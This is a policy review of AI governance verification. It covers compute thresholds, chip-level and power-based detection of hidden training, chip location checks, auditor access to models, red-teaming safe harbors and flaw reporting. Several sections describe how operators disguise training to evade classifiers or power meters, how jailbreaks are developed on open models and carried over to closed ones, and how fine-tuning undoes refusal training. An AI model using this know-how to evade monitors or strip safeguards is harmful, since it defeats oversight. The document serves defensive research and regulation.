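To test the filter directly, researchers would need a large sample of models with training compute counted under the same rules and results from the same tests of dangerous abilities, each run with a fixed allowance of computation. They could then count the dangerous models below the threshold and the harmless ones above it. They would need to repeat this every year, since the main dispute is over how fast the relationship between compute and risk changes. They would also need to try other filters on the same models, such as general benchmark scores or development cost.

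Official records will supply only part of this, because the Commission receives compute figures mostly for models above its threshold, and the important failures are below it. University groups could fill some of the gap by testing models whose weights are public and by running controlled experiments on distillation, in which identical small models are trained with and without a teacher model. *UberWeb* estimates that training an 8-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. At 40% utilization, that is around 34,000 hours on an H100, or under $70,000 at $2 an hour. A well-funded group could afford several such runs.

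California will need the results soonest. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. Under SB 53, it must prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria. The department must also consider whether the definition still identifies models at the frontier, but SB 53 does not require it to count the dangerous models that the definition misses.

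## Can outsiders check chips and workloads without trusting the operator?

Regulators who use compute thresholds rely on figures reported by developers. Ansari reviewed the arrangements in the European Union, the United States and Britain and found no independent technical method for checking those figures or detecting unreported training runs.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model, proposed a way to do both. The scheme has three parts:

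1. Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory, which an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced the weights in any snapshot.
3. Governments track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large stock that inspectors don't know about.

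Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose each chip has a 0.5% chance of inspection and inspectors choose chips independently. They miss any one chip with probability 0.995, so the chance that they sample at least one of the *n* chips in a training run is

1 − 0.995ⁿ.

If inspectors sample 0.5% of chips, their chance of examining at least one chip from a 1,000-chip training run is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. For a 100-chip run, the chance is 39%. For a 10,000-chip run, they could examine one chip in 2,000 and still have a 99.3% chance. This suits a rule aimed at the largest models, because inspectors would almost always sample large runs but usually miss small ones. The calculation doesn't hold for chips missing from the inspectors' list, so the scheme needs its third part.

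### What the developer would have to prove

An inspector who samples a chip gets a snapshot of some weights. The developer hands over a record of the training run it says produced them, including the data, code, settings and copies of the weights saved along the way. The inspector then has to decide whether that run really produced the weights. If it did, the inspector can work out the total compute from the record, or check that the data contained nothing forbidden.

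Repeating the whole training run would be a strong test, but it would double the cost. "Proof-of-learning" methods repeat only random segments, each from one saved copy of the weights to the next. Assuming the chip-hours used to train Llama 3.1 405B cost about $62 million, repeating 1% of the run would cost about $620,000. A treaty body could afford that, but it would also need a cluster capable of training the model.

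Partial repetition is also fragile. Chips round their results, and the same calculation can come out slightly differently the second time, so inspectors have to accept a near match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that a developer might be able to fake results it never computed, and lists tests for catching such fakes as an unsolved research problem.

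The record also contains many trade secrets, which Baker and colleagues suggest protecting with a "trusted cluster". The verifier would supply, secure and operate the cluster's computers. The developer would supervise their use and control everything that left the room, possibly using a metal enclosure to block radio signals. A few such clusters would be enough, but nobody has yet shown that two rival governments would both trust one.

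### Six ways to check, and how they combine

Baker and colleagues, mostly at the research organization RAND, drew on 18 expert interviews and considered only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They say a verifier must confirm that declared work happened as described and that the resulting models meet the rules. It must also confirm that no large undeclared work is happening in known or hidden data centers. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do both.

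| Layer | How it would work | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record and sign what they ran | Clearest view of the work | Current chips are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Some versions fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
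| Analog sensors | Meters measure power and similar signals, and trusted computers check that declared work explains them | Fit existing chips | Imprecise |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Nearly ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people lie |
| Intelligence agencies | States spy on one another | Needs no cooperation | Hard for other countries to confirm |

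The layers reinforce one another. An operator needs engineers to tamper with chips and defeat their security features, and each engineer is a potential whistleblower. If three layers each missed a violation 30% of the time (an invented figure) and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But the failures may not be independent. A hidden data center would escape both taps and meters, because nobody would have installed them there.

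The layers that rely on people are the most ready, though this may not last. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3 and OpenAI listed 287 to GPT-4, but Baker and colleagues point out that automation could shrink these numbers, leaving fewer people to report a violation. They expect operators to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

### Mechanisms inside the chip

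Some of the necessary features already exist. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. Confidential computing shields a calculation from outsiders and can produce an attestation of what ran. NVIDIA, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of it, and the British government's AI institute has piloted it for confidential model tests.

Hardware security features have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities found in comparable Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after they have made the chip, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Verification is harder still between rival states, because the verifier may not trust the company that designed the chip or the factory that made it.

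More ambitious designs would count a chip's operations or stop it from exceeding a limit. In one, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a second processor shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors the AI chip's instructions and data. This gives engineers one boundary to defend, but nobody has published how much the monitoring would slow the chip. Another design spreads thousands of security blocks across the chip. According to Ansari, each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up at most 0.5% of an H100. The least expensive option is to adapt counters that NVIDIA already builds into its chips, but it is also the easiest to attack, because those counters were meant for finding bugs.

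Ansari rates on-chip counting as a research project with no working prototypes, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use. On that estimate, a program that began at the end of 2026 would reach widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari also finds that, of 20 hardware mechanisms, the ones a treaty between rivals would need most are the least mature.

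### Where is the chip?

Location checks are less ambitious and much closer to use. In the "ping-based" version, a trusted server at a known location exchanges signed messages with a chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near the server, provided the chip's signing key is secure, but a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip was smuggled.

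In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require checks on exported AI chips to prevent smuggling. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House in May 2025 with Bill Foster as co-lead, and Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). A July 2025 text, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed ping-based checks among the options, along with on-site audits, periodic certifications by American companies and other mechanisms. An August version (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have required, within a year of enactment, a mechanism that permits "location verification".

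The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the chip security bill by voice vote on March 26, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. The committee's version calls for reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable." The Commerce Department would choose the method, so it could accept audits without ever requiring a ping.

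In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the act would go into a package of changes to the Senate's annual defense bill. By mid-November, Congress had not passed the act, and negotiators expected to release the defense bill's final text in December.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't answer requests for comment. Foster may well be right that NVIDIA can make its chips send a signal, but making that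 signal reliable against a determined smuggler is harder. In 2025, Reuel and colleagues still listed locating chips accurately as an unsolved problem.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections when they should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the objection is sound because sampling works only if the operator can't predict when inspectors will come or which chips they will choose.

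Even a perfect location check would show only that a chip is in a permitted country, not what it is doing there.

### Running the calculation again

If a computation could be repeated exactly, partial checks would not need the tolerance that makes them fragile. Most engineers have assumed that AI chips can't do this, because the order of addition affects rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on its hardware and software.

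Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the order in which chips add numbers is usually predictable. Cankaya tested two widely used programs for running language models on NVIDIA chips, without changing the programs or using special settings. Repeated runs matched in every bit as long as five things stayed the same: the type of chip, the model's weights, the way the chips divided the work, the software versions, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). The operator would have to log one number at each step, the batch size. The exceptions were a few programs for compressed models, which add numbers in whatever order the chip's parts finish.

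Cankaya also built a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor, so a verifier doesn't need to own or trust the same hardware. For one type of block in a small model, the program exactly reproduced the results from four kinds of NVIDIA chip. For the more complicated attention block, it matched all 71 million intermediate values at a length of 4,000 tokens. This makes rounding errors useful evidence, since an operator who secretly changes the software will usually change them too.

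The verifier would again rely on sampling, with the same arithmetic as Shavit's scheme. If an operator misreports 0.1% of its records, checking 3,200 of them gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of the total number of records. For a service handling two trillion tokens a day, this would mean repeating about 0.001% of the day's computation.

But imitating a chip in software is slow. One specialist told Baker and colleagues that it costs about 10,000 times as much as using the real chip. If that applied to Cankaya's program, checking one hundred-thousandth of the work would cost about a tenth as much as doing all of it. Cankaya's estimate is much lower, at tens to hundreds of processors running continuously. The verifier could also use real chips of the same type, but would then have to trust them.

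The result covers only inference on NVIDIA hardware. Training more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Developers can use a predictable order instead, and Cankaya reports that leading developers already prefer to, because it makes training more stable. If exact repetition also works for training, it would repair one of the two weaknesses in Shavit's scheme. Inspectors would still have to make sure that a perfectly repeatable record shows what the chips actually did.

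Checking declared work can also miss work the operator didn't declare. Cankaya and four colleagues proposed a partial remedy at the same workshop. According to MIRI, a gateway built to a design both sides know would sit on every cable into and out of a data center and store fingerprints of the encrypted traffic. Auditors couldn't read the data, but they could ask the operator to send some of it again and compare the fingerprints. A hidden training run inside the building would be less useful if its owner couldn't get the finished model out.

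### Recognizing training from its physical traces

Unlike inference, training works backward through the model and then updates the weights, a step that moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic. Both steps affect how much power a chip draws and when, so a monitor may be able to recognize training without seeing the model or its data.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether training can be detected from nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of GPU and trained a classifier to tell training from everything else, which it did with 98.2% accuracy. They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response, which produced 20 families of disguise. The classifier's accuracy averaged 95.2%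 on families it had not seen, or 92.2% once they included disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier. On the hardest cases it fell to between 43% and 87%.

False alarms matter as much as misses. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that wasn't training. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs at a cloud company are hidden training. The classifier would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 300 other jobs, so three-quarters of its alarms would be false. The company could tolerate that if a phone call could resolve each alarm, but not if each one triggered a government investigation. It could also raise the classifier's threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more of the hidden training.

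The method suits a cloud company monitoring its tenants, because the tenants don't control the readings. An operator that owns its chips could report false readings, so Rahman and Tajdari assume tamper-proof hardware, which doesn't yet exist.

Sensors outside the chip avoid this assumption. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and sampled it 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, using 17 open models and 25 non-AI tasks, and 680 of disguised training. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. It also caught at least 99% of training under three of four disguises that were new to it. For the fourth it caught 48–88%, or at least 98% with an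 extra rule. The researchers wrote that rule with the fourth disguise in mind, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well the method would catch disguises nobody has thought of yet. All four disguises slowed training, by 28% to 69%.

In October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter on a whole facility could detect training, since putting a probe on every chip would take millions of probes. When thousands of chips train one model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the facility's power use rise and fall. This rhythm drifts over time, so the researchers tracked it with a method used in sonar and the search for gravitational waves. The method detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows.

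There are 288 such windows in a day, so a 1% rate means about three false alarms per facility per day. Combining the windows over a whole day brought the rate down to 0.1% per run. At that setting, the method still caught at least 87% of runs using the best disguise the researchers found. The disguise made training less effective, though it didn't slow the chips. In small experiments, the operator needed 93–267% more compute to get an equally good model. A government may accept a meter that misses some cheats if cheating requires this much extra compute.

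These results come from simulated power data, not a real data center. Other workloads with a regular rhythm can also trigger false alarms, and the method assumes that the chips train in sync.

### Checking for departures from declared work

A classifier trained on known disguises may miss unknown ones. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the opposite approach, in which the verifier records how a chip behaves during permitted work and then flags anything that looks different. The study used 23.4 hours of current recordings from one H200 running a very small language model. Although the monitor had learned from no examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five disguises. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference,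 typically within three seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if each chip in a 20,000-chip cluster produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive about 55,000 a day. The study also didn't test an operator who adapts a disguise to the monitor.

The monitor's reliability depends on the original recording. When Kimpson left a permitted task out of the recording, the monitor sounded an alarm almost continuously during that task, so the verifier would at least know that something was wrong. If the operator corrupted the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training while raising no alarms on permitted work. The verifier can test the monitor by arranging its own training runs, but these tests didn't expose every failure. Inspectors would therefore need firm control of the chip when they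 made the recording, and the agreement would have to give them that right.

### How much computing can a power meter rule out?

A compute threshold requires measuring how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a power meter is much worse at this than at recognizing training. Each operation uses energy, but the amount varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The same energy use is therefore consistent with very different amounts of computing.

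They calculate β, the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter can't rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. Ignoring some slack for cooling and other overheads, the energy limit is

β ≈ *h* × (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ) / *r*ₕ.

Here *h* is the fraction of the machine's capacity the declared work uses, *r*ₘₐₓ and *r*ₘᵢₙ are the most and least energy a declared operation might take, and *r*ₕ is the least a hidden operation might take. Suppose the declared work uses half the capacity, each declared operation takes between 1 and 1.4 units of energy, and a hidden one takes 1 unit. Then β is 0.5 × 0.4 / 1 = 0.2, so hidden work equal to a fifth of the machine's capacity would fit within the uncertainty. Hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

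Measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips gave a worst-case β of 1.16. β can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. The worst case may not be achievable in practice, but the researchers found a schedule for hiding work that would reach at least 0.41. With extra restrictions, such as letting the verifier repeat the declared work under the same conditions, β fell as low as 0.059.

The 20,000 chips discussed earlier could do about 10²⁶ operations in 60 days at top speed. If the A100 figures applied to them, a β of 0.41 would leave room for about 4 × 10²⁵ hidden operations, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A β of 0.059 would leave room for about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold for systemic risk. A power meter alone therefore couldn't enforce that threshold on a cluster of this size, but a meter combined with repeated calculations perhaps could.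 This illustrates why Baker and colleagues want several layers.

### What an international agreement would still need

None of these experiments involved a real data center whose owner was trying to deceive a government. Baker and colleagues want pilot programs and teams paid to attack the proposed systems before any state relies on them. These trials would need machine learning researchers and hardware engineers. Diplomats and lawyers would have to decide what inspectors may see and who pays for a shutdown.

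The parties would also have to agree on what happens after an alarm. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verification, warns that an agreement will quickly collapse if the verifier treats every technical bug as a deliberate violation. It recommends testing for typical false alarms beforehand and agreeing on steps for disclosing more information, which must eventually establish whether the cause was error or malice. Machine learning groups can measure the false-alarm rate, but judging how many false accusations two nuclear powers will tolerate is outside their expertise.

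Chips outside the monitored data centers are a further problem. Using simulations for MIRI, Rahman estimated that exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP with small, scattered clusters would take under $4 billion in hardware, which is expensive but within a government's means. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more hopeful about catching developers who split work among cloud companies. But that depends on each company recognizing training on its own chips, and it doesn't cover chips that no cloud company manages. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, which is simple in principle but hard for the millions of chips already sold.

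### The surveillance objection

The risk of spying that Reuel and colleagues saw in chip mechanisms extends to other kinds of monitoring. Network taps, for example, could contain hidden equipment for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. The danger is greatest when the same mechanism can also switch chips off, because whoever controls it could disable the computers of a rival or critic.

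Advocates reply that the system can be narrow. Shavit's design excludes consumer devices, and Baker and colleagues would cover only projects using thousands of chips for months. They would also have both sides inspect the monitoring devices, limit what those devices can transmit, and require several parties to approve any enforcement. A test could reveal nothing beyond "pass" or "fail." Advocates add that the alternative may be less targeted. The United States already restricts chip exports to whole countries, including harmless users, and a reliable way of checking how buyers use their chips might let it relax some of those bans.

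This is a reasonable answer for a treaty about giant data centers, but technology alone won't limit what the system reveals or whom it monitors. Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because the readings reveal nothing directly about a model or its data. However, Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover models' designs and weights, so an attacker might learn much more from a probe installed to detect training. Rahman and Tajdari's readings are also available on every NVIDIA GPU of the past several generations, and their own tests included a laptop. A government that wanted to monitor small users as well would mainly need permission, so the law has to limit whom it may monitor.

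## How much access do outside researchers need?

Chip monitoring can show that a company is training a large model, but not whether the finished model will help a customer write malware. That requires examining the model, which a regulator may not want to leave to the developer. How much outsiders can learn depends largely on what the developer is willing to share.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts access into five categories: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and seeing background information such as training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls the last category "outside-the-box" access. The table combines the two schemes and adds usage logs.

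| What the outsider gets | A question it helps answer | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Will the product explain how to write malware if asked? | Little that customers can't already see |
| Sampling probabilities (how likely the model was to choose each token) | Did the model come close to a harmful answer? | Clues for anyone trying to copy the model |
| Fine-tuning | Can a user remove the safeguards with a little more training? | A way to make a harmful version |
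| Weights and internal activity | Why does the model fail, and could it fail in ways nobody has tried? | The model itself, if the weights leak |
| Training data and documentation | Did the developer train on illegal images? | Trade secrets and personal data |
| Usage logs | How many people ask for medical advice? | Users' private conversations |

### Research that didn't happen

Bucknall and Trager collected 66 AI safety papers published between 2020 and April 2023 to find out which kinds of access researchers used. Of the 37 by company researchers, 26 studied only models that the researchers' own organization had built. Of the 18 by academics, ten studied models with public weights and five used an API, an interface that lets a program send queries. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, relied on an API alone. The sample probably overstates the companies'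 share of the field, because Bucknall and Trager started from the publications of five AI organizations and added papers that cited them.

They also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all academics, said that whether a project went ahead often depended on access. Others described how missing information spoiled results. In one case, a researcher published an explanation of a model's odd behavior that assumed the developer had trained it on human feedback, then learned that the developer hadn't.

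Interviewees also said that queries were enough for much of the evaluation work of the time. Bucknall and Trager therefore propose a "research API" that gives trusted researchers the least access their project needs. It would identify the model answering, show sampling probabilities, allow fine-tuning, offer families of related models, and keep old versions running so that others can repeat an experiment. Keeping old versions running costs money but reveals no secrets, so it is one of the easier requests to grant.

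### Why queries may not be enough

Querying a model can reveal flaws but can't prove that it has none. If an auditor sends 3,000 typical requests and gets no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as one in a thousand, since at that rate the auditor would get the same result about 5% of the time. A service that handled 100 million such requests a day could then give 100,000 dangerous answers in that time. Criminals also don't send typical requests, so the auditor has to guess what they might try.

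White-box access, which includes the model's weights, makes it more efficient to search for inputs that cause misbehavior. An auditor with the weights can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use them to guide the search. Attackers without the weights can do this indirectly, by developing an attack on an open model and trying it on a closed one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives only partial protection, and it forces honest auditors to use the same indirect method as attackers.

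Fine-tuning access lets auditors test whether a model has harmful knowledge that it was trained not to reveal. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the underlying knowledge often remains, and researchers have almost entirely undone such training by fine-tuning models on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who can only send queries might mistake a model's refusal to explain how to make a weapon for a lack of knowledge.

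Casper and colleagues also think that looking inside a model can provide evidence that a flaw is absent. Their example is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor limited to queries can only compare the answers given to conservatives and liberals. An auditor with internal access can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to the user's politics, though a better classifier might have succeeded. If it succeeds, that shows only that the internal activity contains the information, not that the model uses it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

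*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box testing, which works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system will behave in practice. The paper treats the ability to query a model as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Casper and colleagues' position is compatible with this, despite their title, because they want more access when the stakes call for more scrutiny. They also want every audit report to state what access the auditors had, which would take almost no effort and would stop a company from presenting a week of queries as a full inspection.

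Under the hypothetical rule on testing for dangerous abilities, how much access an auditor needs depends on how the developer plans to release the model. If customers can reach it only through a filtered service, the auditor can test much of what matters by querying that service, as long as no one steals the weights. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the auditor should be able to fine-tune the model, because anyone who downloads it can do the same.

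### The developers' reasons for refusing

Developers worry that auditors will leak the weights, which are very valuable to competitors and possibly to criminals. Documentation can reveal trade secrets, and training data and logs can contain personal information. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, but they take the risk of leaks seriously and propose three kinds of safeguard.

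One option is a more flexible API. The auditor sends an analysis to the developer's servers, which run it on the real model and return the results, so the weights never leave the servers. The auditor might practice on a mock model while writing the analysis. Some results, such as the product of the weights and the activations feeding into them, would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Someone would have to settle disputes over which requests are safe.

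Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites on similar terms. The law could bind AI auditors as it binds financial auditors, with confidentiality duties and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies constantly recruit from one another. That is a fair point about know-how, but it is less reassuring about model weights, because auditors would add to the number of people spies could target.

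RUSI, a British defense and security think tank, set up a taskforce on the security of outside access to AI models, with experts from AI companies, evaluators and the security professions. According to RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, the taskforce covers risks to computer systems, information and the models.

### Permission to look for flaws

Even researchers who only need to query a model may not be allowed to. Companies' terms of service usually ban the outputs that safety researchers try to provoke, such as instructions for a crime. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts in the course of public-interest research. Longpre and colleagues withheld most details to protect the researchers, so readers can't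 tell how common such suspensions were. In one case they describe, an artist who documented plagiarism by Midjourney's image generator repeatedly lost access without warning or refunds.

The proposal's 23 authors include computer scientists and specialists in security and law, and it needed all three fields. Lawyers could identify the statutes a company might use to sue researchers, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows civil suits for unauthorized access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which allows them for bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. The machine learning researchers knew that a promise not to sue would be little help to a researcher whose account was closed halfway through an experiment.

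"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" asks companies for two commitments. In the *legal safe harbor*, a company promises not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows its published policy on disclosing vulnerabilities. That policy can require researchers to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep details confidential for a set period, usually 90 days. The company can't be the sole judge of good faith. In the *technical safe harbor*, the company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, to offer independent review of applications for access, and to reinstate accounts it suspended by mistake. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers for the company.

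Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals would gain nothing by calling themselves researchers, because the legal protection depends on what a person did, judged afterward. Judging afterward works for lawsuits but less well for account bans, because a company has to decide within minutes whether to cut off someone who is asking about nerve agents. To do that, it needs to have vetted researchers in advance. A company also can't protect anyone from prosecution. Producing some images is a crime whatever the motive, and only governments can make exceptions.

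A year later, a group of 34 authors turned to what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, explain that many researchers report nothing, or tell one company about a flaw that affects several. The group asks companies to do the following:

- accept a standard report that describes the flaw, how to reproduce it and how often it occurs;
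- protect researchers who follow the rules, as in the 2024 proposal;
- pay rewards for safety flaws as well as conventional security holes;
- provide a proper reporting channel, with an option to stay anonymous, instead of just an email address.

It also proposes a coordination center that would pass each report to every affected company and eventually to the public.

There is little sign that companies have done all this. In early 2024 the existing safe harbors mostly covered traditional security research, and Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the first proposal, although the wording left its scope somewhat unclear. Staff from 24 organizations, including Google and Microsoft, helped write the second proposal, but that doesn't mean the companies adopted it.

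The reporting system has come further, mostly because researchers built it themselves. In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released a working demonstration called FLARE-AI (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Someone reporting a flaw fills in as few as six fields, and the software works out which developers, security agencies and databases should get the report. Doing this by hand for a dozen organizations could take a day or more. The team consulted Anthropic and Google, among others, but only a few organizations have agreed to receive reports directly. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about ways to get past their safeguards (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, 2026).

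Governments could apply some pressure as customers. A policy paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute urges them to favor AI systems that outsiders have evaluated when buying AI.

### An audit inside a sealed computer

Sometimes neither side wants to show the other anything. The developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the questions secret so that the developer can't train on them. Secure enclaves, the protected hardware in Reuel and colleagues' scheme for matching a deployed model to its audit, offer a way out. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype at Cambridge. It works like this:

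1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. An enclave starts up and issues a signed statement of the software it is running, together with an encryption key. The developer and the auditor check the statement. Each then encrypts its own material so that only this enclave can read it.
3. The enclave runs the test and publishes one overall score. It signs the score along with digital fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions. A fingerprint is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file changes it.
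4. When a user later sends a question, another enclave checks that the model it has loaded matches the published fingerprint. It returns the answer with signed proof of which model produced it and how that model scored.

The team ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. At 1.84 tokens a second, the enclave would take about 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens, while the GPU would take about eight minutes.

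At nearly six dollars, the cost of a short test on a small model hardly matters, but model size is a harder problem. To fit the model into the enclave, the researchers compressed it by storing each weight in four bits. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the full-precision version on the GPU. The signed certificates can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike, so users who get the original are relying on an audit of a slightly different model. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves that work with GPUs to cut the overhead to perhaps five times and to run this model uncompressed, but that technology did not yet work across several GPUs at once, which ruled out the largest models.

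Everyone involved also has to trust the company that made the secure hardware, in this case Amazon. Running the audit on several manufacturers' hardware lets each party choose which to trust, but if any one of them is broken, the secrets leak. Alternatively, a developer can use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced a particular score without revealing the model, but Schnabl and colleagues describe this as orders of magnitude slower.

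Either method suits a regulator who already knows what to test. A fixed test that returns one number is much less useful to a researcher who notices something strange in an answer and wants to investigate. Because the enclave holds the weights, its code could in principle examine the model's internal activity too, but someone would have to decide beforehand what to look for.

### Finding out what people do with the models

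All of these methods examine the model, but a legislature deciding whether to worry more about fraud or bad medical advice needs to know what people use it for. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) complained that companies let outsiders test their products for possible harms but gave them no information about actual use. Without that information, it argued, policymakers can't tell which harms are common and may overlook some entirely.

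Companies have since published more. OpenAI, for instance, releases regularly updated statistics on ChatGPT use through a program called Signals, but outsiders still have to accept the company's choice of what to count.

The AI Observatory, led by Anka Reuel and Shayne Longpre, attempts to provide independent data on how people use AI. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that it combines seven existing datasets of conversations that users agreed to share. They contain 85,633 turns (a prompt and its reply) from 24,521 conversations that 5,000 people had with 52 models between 2023 and 2025. Reuel told Guo that no independent source could corroborate the companies' reports, and Longpre said that no single company's report gives the whole picture. The Observatory's data is also biased, since people who agree to share their conversations may avoid the embarrassing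 or illegal ones that a regulator would most like to know about.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in the spring of 2026 in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation nonprofit METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The researchers did not see the conversations. Claude answered their questions about each one, and they received only the categories and totals. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved handing over consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. That result would matter to anyone regulating professional advice, though Claude judged what counted as consequential.

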